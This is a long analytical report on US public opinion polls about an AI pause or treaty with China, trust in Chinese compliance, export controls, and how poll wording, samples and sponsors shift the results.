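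This is the most relevant result so far for an AI agreement. It suggests that people who fear falling behind want to build the technology but still support limiting it jointly with other countries. That would also explain why so many people in the 2018 experiment wanted both investment and cooperation, and why most Americans favor a treaty against weapons they would want the US to build if other countries did.

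The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. If the 2,500 people were divided equally among three groups, it would have had a good chance of detecting a change of seven points but could easily have missed one of three or four. Global cooperation also presumably includes the rivals, and telling people that rivals are building weapons now is quite different from telling them that rivals have refused to sign a treaty or have broken one.

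News about allies increased support for the weapons. Fear alone can't explain this, because nobody needs autonomous weapons to defend themselves from an ally. People may infer that a weapon is more acceptable or more useful if friendly countries are building it.

The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment that Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support for using autonomous weapons, but describing the opponent as a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Neither description named a country, so naming China could still have an effect.

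### Experiments on AI agreements

Researchers have also begun to test which kinds of AI agreement people prefer. They mostly use *conjoint experiments*, in which respondents compare two proposals whose features vary at random. From thousands of these comparisons, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support for a proposal.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, describe one with 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China, conducted between June and August 2024. The proposals varied in four ways:

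- how many of the world's 195 countries took part (40, 80, 120 or 160);
- who led the drafting (the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together);
- how strongly the agreement was enforced, from no enforcement to global enforcement;
- what it covered, such as user data, job losses or autonomous weapons.

In the pooled results, respondents most strongly preferred broad participation. They also preferred some form of enforcement and leadership by the United Nations. The preference for broad participation suggests that mutual restraint is more popular than unilateral restraint. But even an agreement among 160 countries could leave out China. The experiment presented China as a possible leader, but never as a country that refused to join. The pooled results also include many people in China.

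*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in seven countries in December 2025, with 14,239 respondents, 2,012 of them American. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave responsibility to either governments or technology companies, and applied at either the national or the international level. Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large.

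Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety but no clear preference between national and international rules. Respondents in China preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are more reluctant to accept international governance because of their countries' competitive position. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary competition, and respondents may also have had other reasons, such as distrust of international organizations.

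The American result is less favorable to international rules than the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, in which more people preferred international regulation than national. But it doesn't show opposition, since respondents across the seven countries rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale. Preferences for international rules were also stronger for AI in warfare than in the workplace or policing, possibly because people see more need for other countries to follow the same rules in warfare.

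Neither experiment varied whether China took part, kept its promises or let inspectors check that it had. The enforcement levels in the six-country study are the closest substitute, but a general preference for enforcement doesn't show how many people would accept an agreement with China that included inspections.

Two much smaller experiments, with 39 and 40 American participants, tried to change attitudes toward international cooperation on superintelligent AI. One asked participants a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of such an AI. The other asked participants to imagine being president and deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise had a significant effect.

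With 20 people in each of two groups, such a small experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is more than 40 points, such as 29 percent against 71 percent. Support for cooperation also had little room to rise, because participants' average agreement that a joint international project would be better than a race was already between 5.6 and 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. The lack of an effect is therefore almost no evidence about whether such arguments work.

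### What happened when researchers varied other countries' conduct on climate

Climate policy resembles an AI agreement in that each country bears the burden of its own restraint, everyone shares the benefit, and each government has an excuse to wait for the others. It also involves China, the world's largest emitter. Climate policy researchers, unlike those studying AI policy, have asked directly how people react when other countries do too little.

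Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and distinguished two ways a country can respond to another's behavior. It can match that behavior, cutting its use of fossil fuels only if others do, or it can keep cutting and punish the others in other ways, such as with economic sanctions. They found little enthusiasm for matching but considerable support for sanctions and public criticism, particularly against countries violating a treaty.

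Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target for emissions. Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer ran experiments in the United States and China that gave respondents information about other countries' failure to meet their commitments. Their conclusion is the title of their 2019 article, *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*.

If people thought about AI in the same way, a Chinese refusal or violation would reduce support for an agreement much less than politicians assume. This is probably true to some extent, because people who regard advanced AI as dangerous in itself have a reason to want less of it at home whatever China decides, as people who dislike pollution do. Given the preference for sanctions, a poll that offers only keeping to the agreement or abandoning it as responses to Chinese cheating leaves out what may be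 the most popular response. The United States could impose sanctions such as tighter restrictions on exports of advanced chips.

But there are at least three reasons to expect a stronger reaction on AI. A country that secretly develops more powerful AI might gain a weapon against other countries, which it wouldn't get by burning more coal. A country that cuts emissions on its own also gets some local benefits, such as cleaner air, while one that pauses AI on its own gives up products people might want and still faces some of the danger. Finally, climate change is gradual, so a government that discovers cheating usually has years to respond. It might have much less time to catch up in AI, or voters might at least believe so.

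The experiments on autonomous weapons support this caution, since telling people about other countries' weapons programs did increase support for American ones. A pause on AI development would probably fall between the two cases. Most AI systems are commercial products, but politicians routinely describe them as the key to military power, and the reaction to a Chinese violation may depend on whether people think of AI as a commercial or a military technology.

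### A design that would measure the effect of China's conduct

A pollster could use one experiment to answer much of the question of how support depends on what China does. Everyone would read the same proposal, that American companies stop developing AI systems more powerful than today's for two years, along with one sentence on the benefits and one on the costs. A computer would then randomly add one of several sentences about China, or none.

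| Group | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| China not mentioned | None |
| China pauses too | "China will also pause." |
| China carries on | "China will not pause." |
| China cheats | "China agreed to pause too, but has secretly broken the agreement." |

Everyone then answers the same question: "In this situation, do you support or oppose a pause by American companies?" They can also say they are not sure.

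The most important comparison is between the group told that China pauses and the group told that it carries on. Both groups read about China, so the difference in support comes from what China does rather than from the mention of China. Comparing the group told that China carries on with the group told that it cheats shows whether a broken promise affects support more than a refusal. The group that reads nothing about China stands in for an ordinary pause poll, which can then be compared with the other groups.

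If the sentence in which China carries on also included "and may take the lead in AI", the difference in support between groups would reflect both China's refusal and a prediction about its consequences. A pollster who wanted to test both should show the longer sentence to a separate group.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula is

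n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of people in each group and p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If support falls from 60 to 50 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people in each group. Four groups would need 1,540 people, which is within the range of an ordinary national poll.

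Suppose support for a pause was 60 percent with no mention of China, 68 percent if China also paused, 50 percent if it carried on and 45 percent if it cheated, with a margin of error of about seven points on each difference. The pollster could conclude that China's participation matters a good deal, and that a poll that doesn't mention China overstates support for pausing alone and understates support for pausing together with China. The five-point gap between China refusing to pause and cheating could be chance.

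Some questions would require more people:

| Goal | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 60% to 50% | 385 |
| The same, correcting for all six comparisons among four groups | About 590 |
| The same, also allowing for weights that widen margins as much as a 23% smaller sample would | About 770 |
| Detect a fall from 60% to 55%, with no corrections | About 1,530 |

Measuring differences between the parties takes especially large samples. To find out whether China's refusal reduces support by ten points more among Republicans than among Democrats, a pollster would need roughly 770 members of each party in each of the two groups compared. Most polls that report how the parties differ on AI and China are far too small for that.

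After the main question, the pollster could ask respondents who read nothing about China which countries they had imagined pausing, and ask the other groups whether they believed the sentence they had read, since some people will doubt that China would ever pause. The main comparison should still include these doubters. The wording may have caused their doubts, and leaving them out would make the groups differ in ways that random assignment is meant to prevent.

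Another 385 people could read that China will pause and that international inspectors will check both countries. If support were clearly higher in that group than in the one told only that China will pause, verification would be worth emphasizing in a treaty proposal. People who read about cheating could also choose among resuming development immediately, demanding inspections and imposing sanctions while the American pause continued. Based on the climate research, many might choose sanctions.

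## What Americans believe about China's position and its compliance

Americans' beliefs about China can affect how they answer poll questions about what it might do. A warning that the United States could lose its lead means little to someone who thinks China is already ahead, and someone who expects China to cheat may not take a question about a joint pause seriously. Few Americans think their country leads in AI, and about three-quarters don't trust China to keep an AI agreement. Many of those who distrust China probably favor a treaty anyway. Majorities in several polls also want to slow China down by denying it American technology.

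### Who is ahead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that three times as many people thought China was ahead of the United States in developing AI as thought the reverse. A third were not sure. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from its probability panel in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

| Group | US ahead | About equal | China ahead | Not sure |
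|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| Republicans and leaners | 17% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Democrats and leaners | 9% | 16% | 43% | 32% |
| Men | 18% | 22% | 31% | 29% |
| Women | 7% | 14% | 41% | 37% |
| Use AI chatbots | 16% | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Don't use AI chatbots | 9% | 16% | 36% | 38% |

In June, only 17 percent of Republicans thought the United States was leading China in AI. President Trump said in September that it was. Chatbot users were more likely than other people to say the United States was ahead, less likely to be unsure, and equally likely to say China was ahead.

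Respondents had to decide for themselves what "more advanced" meant. Some may have compared the best chatbots, and others robots, factories or surveillance cameras. The answers are better evidence of China's reputation than of its position in any particular technology. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in key US-allied countries also increasingly see China as the leader.

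Americans' beliefs about who is ahead complicate the polling questions about falling behind. In April 2026, Change Research made voters choose between stricter AI rules and protecting the American lead, and a majority chose the rules. Two months later, only about one in eight people surveyed by Pew Research Center thought the United States was ahead. If the voters in April had the same beliefs, some of those who didn't see the United States as ahead may have chosen stricter rules because they didn't think there was a lead to lose, and some may have chosen the other option because they wanted to catch up.

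Believing that China is ahead doesn't seem to reduce Americans' support for a joint pause much, although it gives them an extra reason to object, since a pause would roughly preserve China's lead. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead, yet they are also more likely to want a pause, at least when pollsters don't specify which countries would take part.

### How much American leadership matters

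In the same survey, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. RAND asked respondents how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI development and use, on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public agrees with the Trump administration that AI is a competition the country must win.

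Most of the gap between 72 and 43 percent comes from the cutoff each organization used. A 6 out of 10 is barely above the middle of the scale, and many people who chose it might have told Pew Research Center that leadership was "somewhat important". The two surveys' results are much closer when only 9s and 10s are counted as the highest ratings.

| Survey | Highest ratings | Middle ratings | Lowest ratings |
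|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 44% (9 or 10) | 40% (5 to 8) | 15% (0 to 4) |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 43% (extremely or very important) | 34% (somewhat important) | 22% (not too or not at all important) |

The scales can be lined up in other ways, and the surveys were more than a year apart, so the remaining differences don't show whether opinion changed. But the two results are compatible. Roughly four in ten Americans care a great deal about leading in AI, and most of the rest care to some degree. "Crucial" fits the first group but is too strong for someone who chose a 6.

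Neither organization let respondents reject the idea of a race. American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, did so in a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters in May 2026. In the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), 32 percent called winning the AI race very important, 18 percent called it somewhat important and 10 percent said it was not important. Another 25 percent chose the answer that AI is not a race because "everyone benefits from technological progress". The remaining 15 percent were not sure. (The think tank's summary gives 54 percent for the two "important" answers combined, but its detailed results add up to 50.)

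Among Democrats, 35 percent said AI is not a race and 21 percent said winning was very important. Some people who told other pollsters that leadership was "somewhat important" may have gone along with the question's premise without believing that AI is a race.

Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of people aged 65 and older called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to say so, at 54 percent to 34 percent. Rules on AI may have broader appeal than leadership. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a survey in which more people supported AI guardrails than thought it important for the United States to lead China in technology. The sponsor was a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and other creative workers, who have their own reasons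 to want AI companies regulated.

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. 38 percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose 6 or higher, almost identical to the answers on American leadership. But people who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, while being about as concerned about Chinese leadership as everyone else. RAND infers that worry about a Chinese lead reflects general rivalry with China more than fear of AI.

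*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a second RAND paper on the survey, reports a correlation of 0.56 between the two ratings. That is a strong relationship, but some people may still fear a Chinese lead without caring much whether America has one. They could be receptive to an agreement that keeps any country from getting far ahead.

### Whom Americans trust to run powerful AI

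RAND's respondents also cared about safety. Seventy-eight percent rated the importance of having a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher. Forty-eight percent rated it a 10, compared with 37 percent who gave American leadership a 10.

RAND then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above", but among people who picked a specific arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

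Sargent and colleagues regard this as evidence that Americans see AI as a national competition and still trust international bodies to oversee it. The evidence for that trust is weaker than it sounds, because a public-private partnership could consist entirely of the US government and American companies, and a multinational partnership could include Britain and Japan but exclude China. The researchers also treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but supporters of a pause or a ban might well have chosen it, since it was the closest answer for someone who doesn't want anybody to operate such systems.

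The paper's statistical model shows more clearly whether the two views conflict. It estimates how each attitude changes the odds of choosing a given arrangement over "none of the above", holding the other attitudes, age, income and sex constant. The percentages below are changes in those odds, converted from the paper's published estimates.

| One extra point on the 0–10 scale for | Multinational partnership | US government |
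|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring AI | +23% | +12% |
| Importance of American leadership | +18% | +26% |
| Concern about Chinese leadership | −4% (could be chance) | +14% |

People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose almost any specific arrangement, including a multinational one. If wanting to lead conflicted with trusting international oversight, they would have been less likely to choose the multinational one. Older generations, who cared most about American leadership in 2026, were also more likely than Generation Z to favor a multinational partnership.

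Someone who rated their concern about China at 10 would have about two and a half times the odds of preferring the US government to a multinational partnership as a similar person who rated it at 5. Sargent and colleagues suggest that the US and China may have to ease their wider rivalry before Americans accept oversight by non-American institutions. That goes a little far, because people more concerned about China were more likely to choose American institutions but not clearly less likely to choose multinational ones.

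So most Americans can probably want their country to build the best AI and still want several countries to supervise it. It would be hard to have both if supervision slowed the leading country down, but RAND did not ask about that case.

### Whether China would keep an agreement

The most direct question about compliance comes from a May 2024 McLaughlin survey, which asked 2,000 registered voters how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep any international agreement limiting AI development. America's New Majority Project reports that 4 percent had a great deal of trust, 14 percent had some and 74 percent had none.

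| Voters | At least some trust | No trust | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 74% | 9% |
| Republicans | 13% | 82% | 5% |
| Democrats | 24% | 66% | 9% |
| Independents | 14% | 74% | 12% |
| Baby boomers and older | 6% | 89% | 5% |
| Generation X | 12% | 83% | 5% |
| Millennials | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Generation Z | 49% | 30% | 20% |

Most voters in both parties distrusted China, and views differed much more by age than by party. The shift against limits followed the same pattern. It was largest among baby boomers and nearly absent in Generation Z, so doubts about compliance may have contributed to it as much as the warning about Chinese leadership did.

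McLaughlin's answer scale probably exaggerated the intensity of the distrust, because it offered "great deal of trust", "somewhat trust" and "no trust" but no option for people who had only a little trust. Pew included such an option in a March 2025 survey of 3,605 American adults. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how much people trusted different governments "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively".

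| Americans' trust to regulate AI effectively | A lot or some | Not too much | None at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13% | 26% | 49% | 11% |
| United States | 44% | 32% | 15% | 9% |
| European Union | 43% | 25% | 15% | 16% |

Seventy-six percent had little or no trust in China, almost the same as McLaughlin's 74 percent, but only 49 percent had none. If the voters McLaughlin polled felt similarly, perhaps a third of those who answered "no trust" would have chosen a milder answer.

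The questions also measure different things. China could regulate AI strictly at home and still break an international agreement, and someone might doubt that Chinese officials would regulate AI well without thinking they would lie to inspectors. Fewer than half of Americans trusted even their own government on this question, so some of the distrust of China must reflect doubt that any government can handle AI.

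General feelings about China probably influence both results. In all 25 countries surveyed, people with a favorable opinion of China were more likely to trust it to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). American opinion of China has improved since 2024. On the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), China's average rating rose from an all-time low of 26 in August 2024 to 39 in July 2026, according to Kafura's *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (2026). It rose from 20 to 31 among Republicans and from 29 to 45 among Democrats.

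McLaughlin asked about compliance three months before that low point, so the 74 percent figure may be too high for 2026. Even so, most Americans probably don't expect China to keep its word now. In November 2026, 28 percent called China an enemy of the United States and 32 percent called it unfriendly, according to YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026). Only 21 percent called it friendly or an ally.

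### Why distrust need not mean opposition

People who distrust a rival may still want an agreement if they expect to detect cheating in time. Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on inspections and satellites for this reason. Sargent and colleagues describe how a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could do something similar for AI by keeping a register of approved operators, inspecting the facilities where companies train AI models, and requiring technical reports from systems in use.

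A simple model shows how much inspection could matter. Let c be the chance that China cheats and d the chance that inspectors catch it early enough for the United States to respond. Suppose the agreement brings a benefit B if China complies, does damage L if China cheats undetected, and brings neither if inspectors catch the cheating in time. The agreement is then better than nothing if

(1 − c) × B > c × (1 − d) × L

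For someone who thinks there is a 75 percent chance that China will cheat, and who considers the possible benefit and damage equally large, an agreement without inspections is a bad bet, because the expected benefit is 0.25 and the expected damage is 0.75. If inspectors would catch four out of five violations, the expected damage falls to 0.15 and the agreement becomes a good bet. The break-even detection rate is two-thirds.

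If that person thought a secret Chinese lead would do three times as much damage as a successful agreement would do good, inspectors would need to catch about 89 percent of violations. Inspections may also deter cheating, which would lower both thresholds. Many respondents may have the same intuition, though few do this arithmetic.

The polls suggest that many voters who distrust China still favor an AI treaty. In the Maryland program's 2024 survey, also of registered voters, 77 percent favored a treaty on large-scale AI with an agency to inspect members' projects. If that survey and McLaughlin's reflect the same public, at least 51 percent of voters both favored such a treaty and had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with AI limits. The treaty question did not name China, and some supporters might have answered differently if it had.

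Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters from May 8 to 10, 2026, for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77 percent supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, 9 percent opposed it and 14 percent were not sure. In 2024, 82 percent of Republicans had no trust in Chinese compliance. Unless that share had fallen to 23 percent or less by 2026, some Republicans supported negotiating an agreement with China while having no trust that it would comply.

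The wording was about as favorable to an agreement as it could be. Respondents read that Trump could "force" China to accept American rules and that America, not China, would set the global standard. They also read that the agreement would keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons and keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, without slowing American companies down. The question did not mention that China might cheat. The result shows that Republican voters don't reject every deal with a country they distrust, but it is poor evidence of how many would support mutual restraint.

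No public poll appears to have asked Americans whether inspections would make them more willing to support signing an AI agreement with China, whether they think inspectors could catch Chinese violations, or what the United States should do if China broke the agreement. These gaps are serious because two people who both have "no trust" in China could draw opposite conclusions, with one wanting strict inspections and the other no treaty at all.

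### Slowing China directly

Export controls are a way to restrain China without relying on its promises. The United States can refuse to sell advanced AI models, computer chips or chipmaking equipment. American companies lose some sales but can keep developing AI as fast as they like.

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,228 people online from January 19 to 21, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. In its *AIPI Toplines*, 63 percent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries, and 15 percent did not. Respondents had first read arguments on both sides. Supporters warned that China relies on American technology to improve its models and that terrorists could use powerful models. Critics said controls would threaten innovation, favor large companies and be hard to enforce. Neither side mentioned that China might retaliate.

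The institute also described two ways to "help the US retain a lead over China". Forty-five percent preferred export controls and security requirements to slow China's development of powerful AI, and 25 percent preferred subsidies and lighter regulation to speed up American development. Thirty percent were not sure. Republicans preferred restricting China by 45 to 27 percent, so the administration had not persuaded most of its own voters to favor deregulation.

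People who dislike subsidies or want AI companies regulated had reason to choose export controls whatever they thought of China, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that people would rather slow China than speed up America. The question also didn't offer an agreement between the two countries as an option.

By 2026, Congress was considering several bills on chip exports. On June 18, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,023 likely voters about three of them, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports the results, which are shown here with the 2025 question on models.

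| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Republicans in support | Democrats in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries (January 2025) | 63% | 15% | 66% | 62% |
| AI OVERWATCH Act: more congressional oversight of advanced chip exports to countries of concern | 66% | 13% | 72% | 63% |
| MATCH Act: require allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment sold to China | 63% | 14% | 77% | 59% |
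| Chip Security Act: require exporters to add security checks and report signs of diversion to banned users | 60% | 15% | 68% | 57% |

Republicans supported all three chip bills more than Democrats did, though Democrats are usually more supportive of pauses and safety rules. In the same poll, 64 percent said the government should restrict advanced chip sales "when national security requires it", while 25 percent wanted to maximize exports. The reference to national security makes the first option hard to reject.

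In an American Compass poll, 58 percent of respondents wanted to ban all AI chip sales to China, 33 percent would sell only less advanced chips and 9 percent would sell the most advanced ones. Half of Democrats and 67 percent of Republicans wanted a complete ban. Respondents heard arguments for each position and had no "unsure" option.

Support is softer than these results suggest, because many people have no firm opinion on the subject. In April 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults about policies that "restrict China's access to critical technologies, such as AI", and let them answer that they neither approved nor disapproved. Forty-four percent chose that answer, while 40 percent approved and 17 percent disapproved, according to Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025). Among people who took a side, 70 percent approved, compared with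 81 percent in the AI Policy Institute's question on models.

In Change Research's March 2025 survey, a majority wanted to slow China's AI development, but voters were divided on whether existing policies were doing so, according to Swartz.

Some Americans favor export controls for reasons other than winning a race. American Compass asked people who supported restrictions which argument they found most convincing. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44 percent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, while 17 percent chose the argument that America should build the biggest possible lead. Someone with the first view might also want American AI to develop slowly, and export controls could make that feel safer by slowing China's progress too.

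Export controls might give American negotiators something to trade, but they could also complicate an agreement, because China might refuse to limit its AI while the United States was trying to keep it behind. No pollster appears to have asked whether Americans would sell China more chips in return for a verified pause. Even the voters most hostile to China may be open to a deal. American Compass identified a group who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports. Shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, they preferred a deal to increase economic cooperation over a hard line by 55 to 24 percent.

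## How wording, samples and sponsors move the numbers

In the McLaughlin survey, support for limits on American AI fell 16 points once voters had considered China. Polling decisions unrelated to China can move a result just as far. The largest shifts come from changing the alternative offered to respondents. Pollsters also decide whether to let people say they are unsure, whom to survey and how to describe each option. A sponsor with a cause can influence all of these decisions.

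### The alternative on offer

In January 2025 and June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between three policies, two at a time. The policies were a temporary ban on building AI systems beyond those that already exist, no regulation of AI systems, and mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models.

| Choice | January 2025, 1,228 respondents | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters |
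|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 48% to 18%, 34% not sure | 63% to 17%, 19% not sure |
| Ban or safety mandates | 20% to 58%, 22% not sure | 21% to 66%, 13% not sure |
| Safety mandates or no regulation | 73% to 7%, 20% not sure | 78% to 8%, 14% not sure |

In June 2026, support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was safety mandates than when it was no regulation. That difference is more than twice the drop in the McLaughlin survey. Mandates also restrict AI companies, so the lower support doesn't mean that voters turned against restraint.

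The AI Policy Institute found the same thing when it asked about a ban on new data centers in the respondent's community, worded the same way each time. Fifty-seven percent chose the ban over data centers with no rules specific to AI, but 38 percent chose it over data centers with safety, security and transparency rules.

Seeing only one of these comparisons can mislead a reader. The institute ran the January 2025 poll for Transformer, an AI news publication. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, the public would rather "halt AI development entirely" than let it go unchecked. But fewer than half chose the ban, which covered only systems larger than existing ones. The article doesn't mention that the ban lost to safety mandates by 38 points, although it links to the full results.

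Answers to questions about China also depend on the alternative offered. A pause will look more popular when the alternative is an unregulated race with China than when it is a treaty on safety standards.

### Eight questions about federal oversight

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent.

| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | Against |
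|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Required safety tests before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% |
| Government focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal safety review | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review before release | Oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
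| Government testing for national security risks | Oppose | 59% | 23% |

The institute calls these "framings", but they also describe different policies, so the 19-point range doesn't measure wording alone. The policies' strictness doesn't explain the order, though. Government testing got the least support, although the question described tests that officials were already arranging with AI companies. A bill that would make safety tests compulsory got 12 points more.

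The arguments may explain some of that gap, because national rivalry was a reason to oppose oversight in one question and to support it in the other. In one, critics of government testing warned that it could "slow down American AI development". In the other, supporters of the bill said it would stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology.

Another of the eight questions gave staying "ahead of foreign competitors" as a reason to avoid new review requirements. Sixty-nine percent still preferred safety review, more than in three of the other four forced choices. As in the Fox News poll, briefly citing rivals as a reason to hurry doesn't seem to have reduced support for caution much.

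### Did support for a ban grow?

The share of respondents who preferred the ban to no regulation rose from 48 to 63 percent in 17 months. The two polls had margins of error of 3.5 and 4.2 points. Because the samples were separate, the margin for the difference between them is √(3.5² + 4.2²), or about 5.5 points, so the 15-point rise is too large to be chance.

The difference between the two polls may still come from their samples and wording rather than a change of opinion. The first poll covered respondents in general, while the second covered likely voters, who tend to be older and more interested in politics. The AI Policy Institute also changed the wording of the ban from systems "larger" than existing ones to systems "more powerful" than existing ones. A company can make a system more powerful without making it larger, so the second ban was broader.

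The share choosing no regulation hardly moved. The share who were not sure fell from 34 to 19 percent, nearly as much as support for the ban rose. Among people who made a choice, support for the ban rose from 73 to 79 percent, barely more than the margin of error for that comparison. When the alternative was safety mandates instead of no regulation, 26 percent of those who made a choice picked the ban in 2025 and 24 percent did in 2026.

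Likely voters are more willing to give an opinion. In America's New Majority Project's 2024 survey, 14 percent of likely voters and 21 percent of less likely voters couldn't choose between limits and speed. But the survey included so few less likely voters that leaving them out would have lowered the overall undecided share only from 15 to 14 percent. The AI Policy Institute's first sample probably included more people who rarely vote, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point fall in uncertainty.

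In 2026, the institute also gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, some of whom may have been choosing "not sure" to finish quickly. AI had been in the news much more by then, and some people must have formed an opinion for the first time. The comparison is decent evidence that fewer voters are undecided, but weak evidence that support for a ban has grown among those who already had a view.

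### What happens to people who are not sure

In the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 poll, between 20 and 39 percent of respondents were unsure on each policy question. In the Program for Public Consultation's Maryland survey of August 2025, only 0 or 1 percent of respondents nationally gave no answer to nearly every question. They had read a briefing, which must have helped some of them decide, but the survey also gave them no "not sure" option.

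One bill in the January 2025 poll would have given the US AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis and promoted international collaboration on AI standards. Forty-seven percent supported it, 16 percent opposed it and 38 percent were not sure. A pollster who left out the undecided could report 75 percent support from the same answers.

Both figures are valid, but the higher one depends on the assumption that undecided people would split like everyone else, and they might not. If everyone who was unsure in January 2025 had chosen no regulation over the ban, no regulation would have won by 52 to 48 percent. That is very unlikely, but it shows that a 30-point lead could be reversed when a third of people are undecided.

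Uncertainty also varies with who is polled. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 34 percent of less likely voters didn't know whether Chinese leadership in AI or rapid American development was the greater risk, compared with 20 percent of likely voters. Polls of all adults should therefore find more people undecided about China than polls of likely voters do, if they let people answer "don't know".

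### Volunteers and random samples

The AI Policy Institute in 2026 and the Maryland program in 2025 both recruited respondents through Cint, a marketplace for opt-in panels. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three online surveys from opt-in sources with three from probability-based panels. Pew uses a probability panel itself, so it has some interest in the result.

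Part of the problem is that some volunteers click through surveys to collect the reward. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's head of survey methods, explains in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (2026) that these people tend to give positive answers, like "yes" or "approve".

Such answers distort small percentages much more than large ones. Suppose that 5 percent of a sample agrees with everything. If 80 percent of the honest respondents support a policy, the poll will show 81 percent. If only 1 percent hold some unusual view, the poll will show 6 percent, six times the true figure. Careless volunteers are therefore a poor explanation for the large majorities in favor of AI safety rules, but they could make a rare view look more common than it is.

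In the McLaughlin survey, 16 percent of Generation Z had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep an AI agreement, compared with 1 percent of baby boomers and older voters. Kennedy warns that opt-in polls have produced false results for young adults in particular. McLaughlin doesn't explain in its methodology note how it recruited the people it invited, but if many were volunteers, careless answers may have inflated the 16 percent figure.

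Careless answers would also help explain why Generation Z's preference for limits barely changed after the warning about China, since respondents who didn't read the warning couldn't react to it. The size of the age gap is therefore somewhat doubtful, though young people may really be less suspicious of China, as other surveys suggest.

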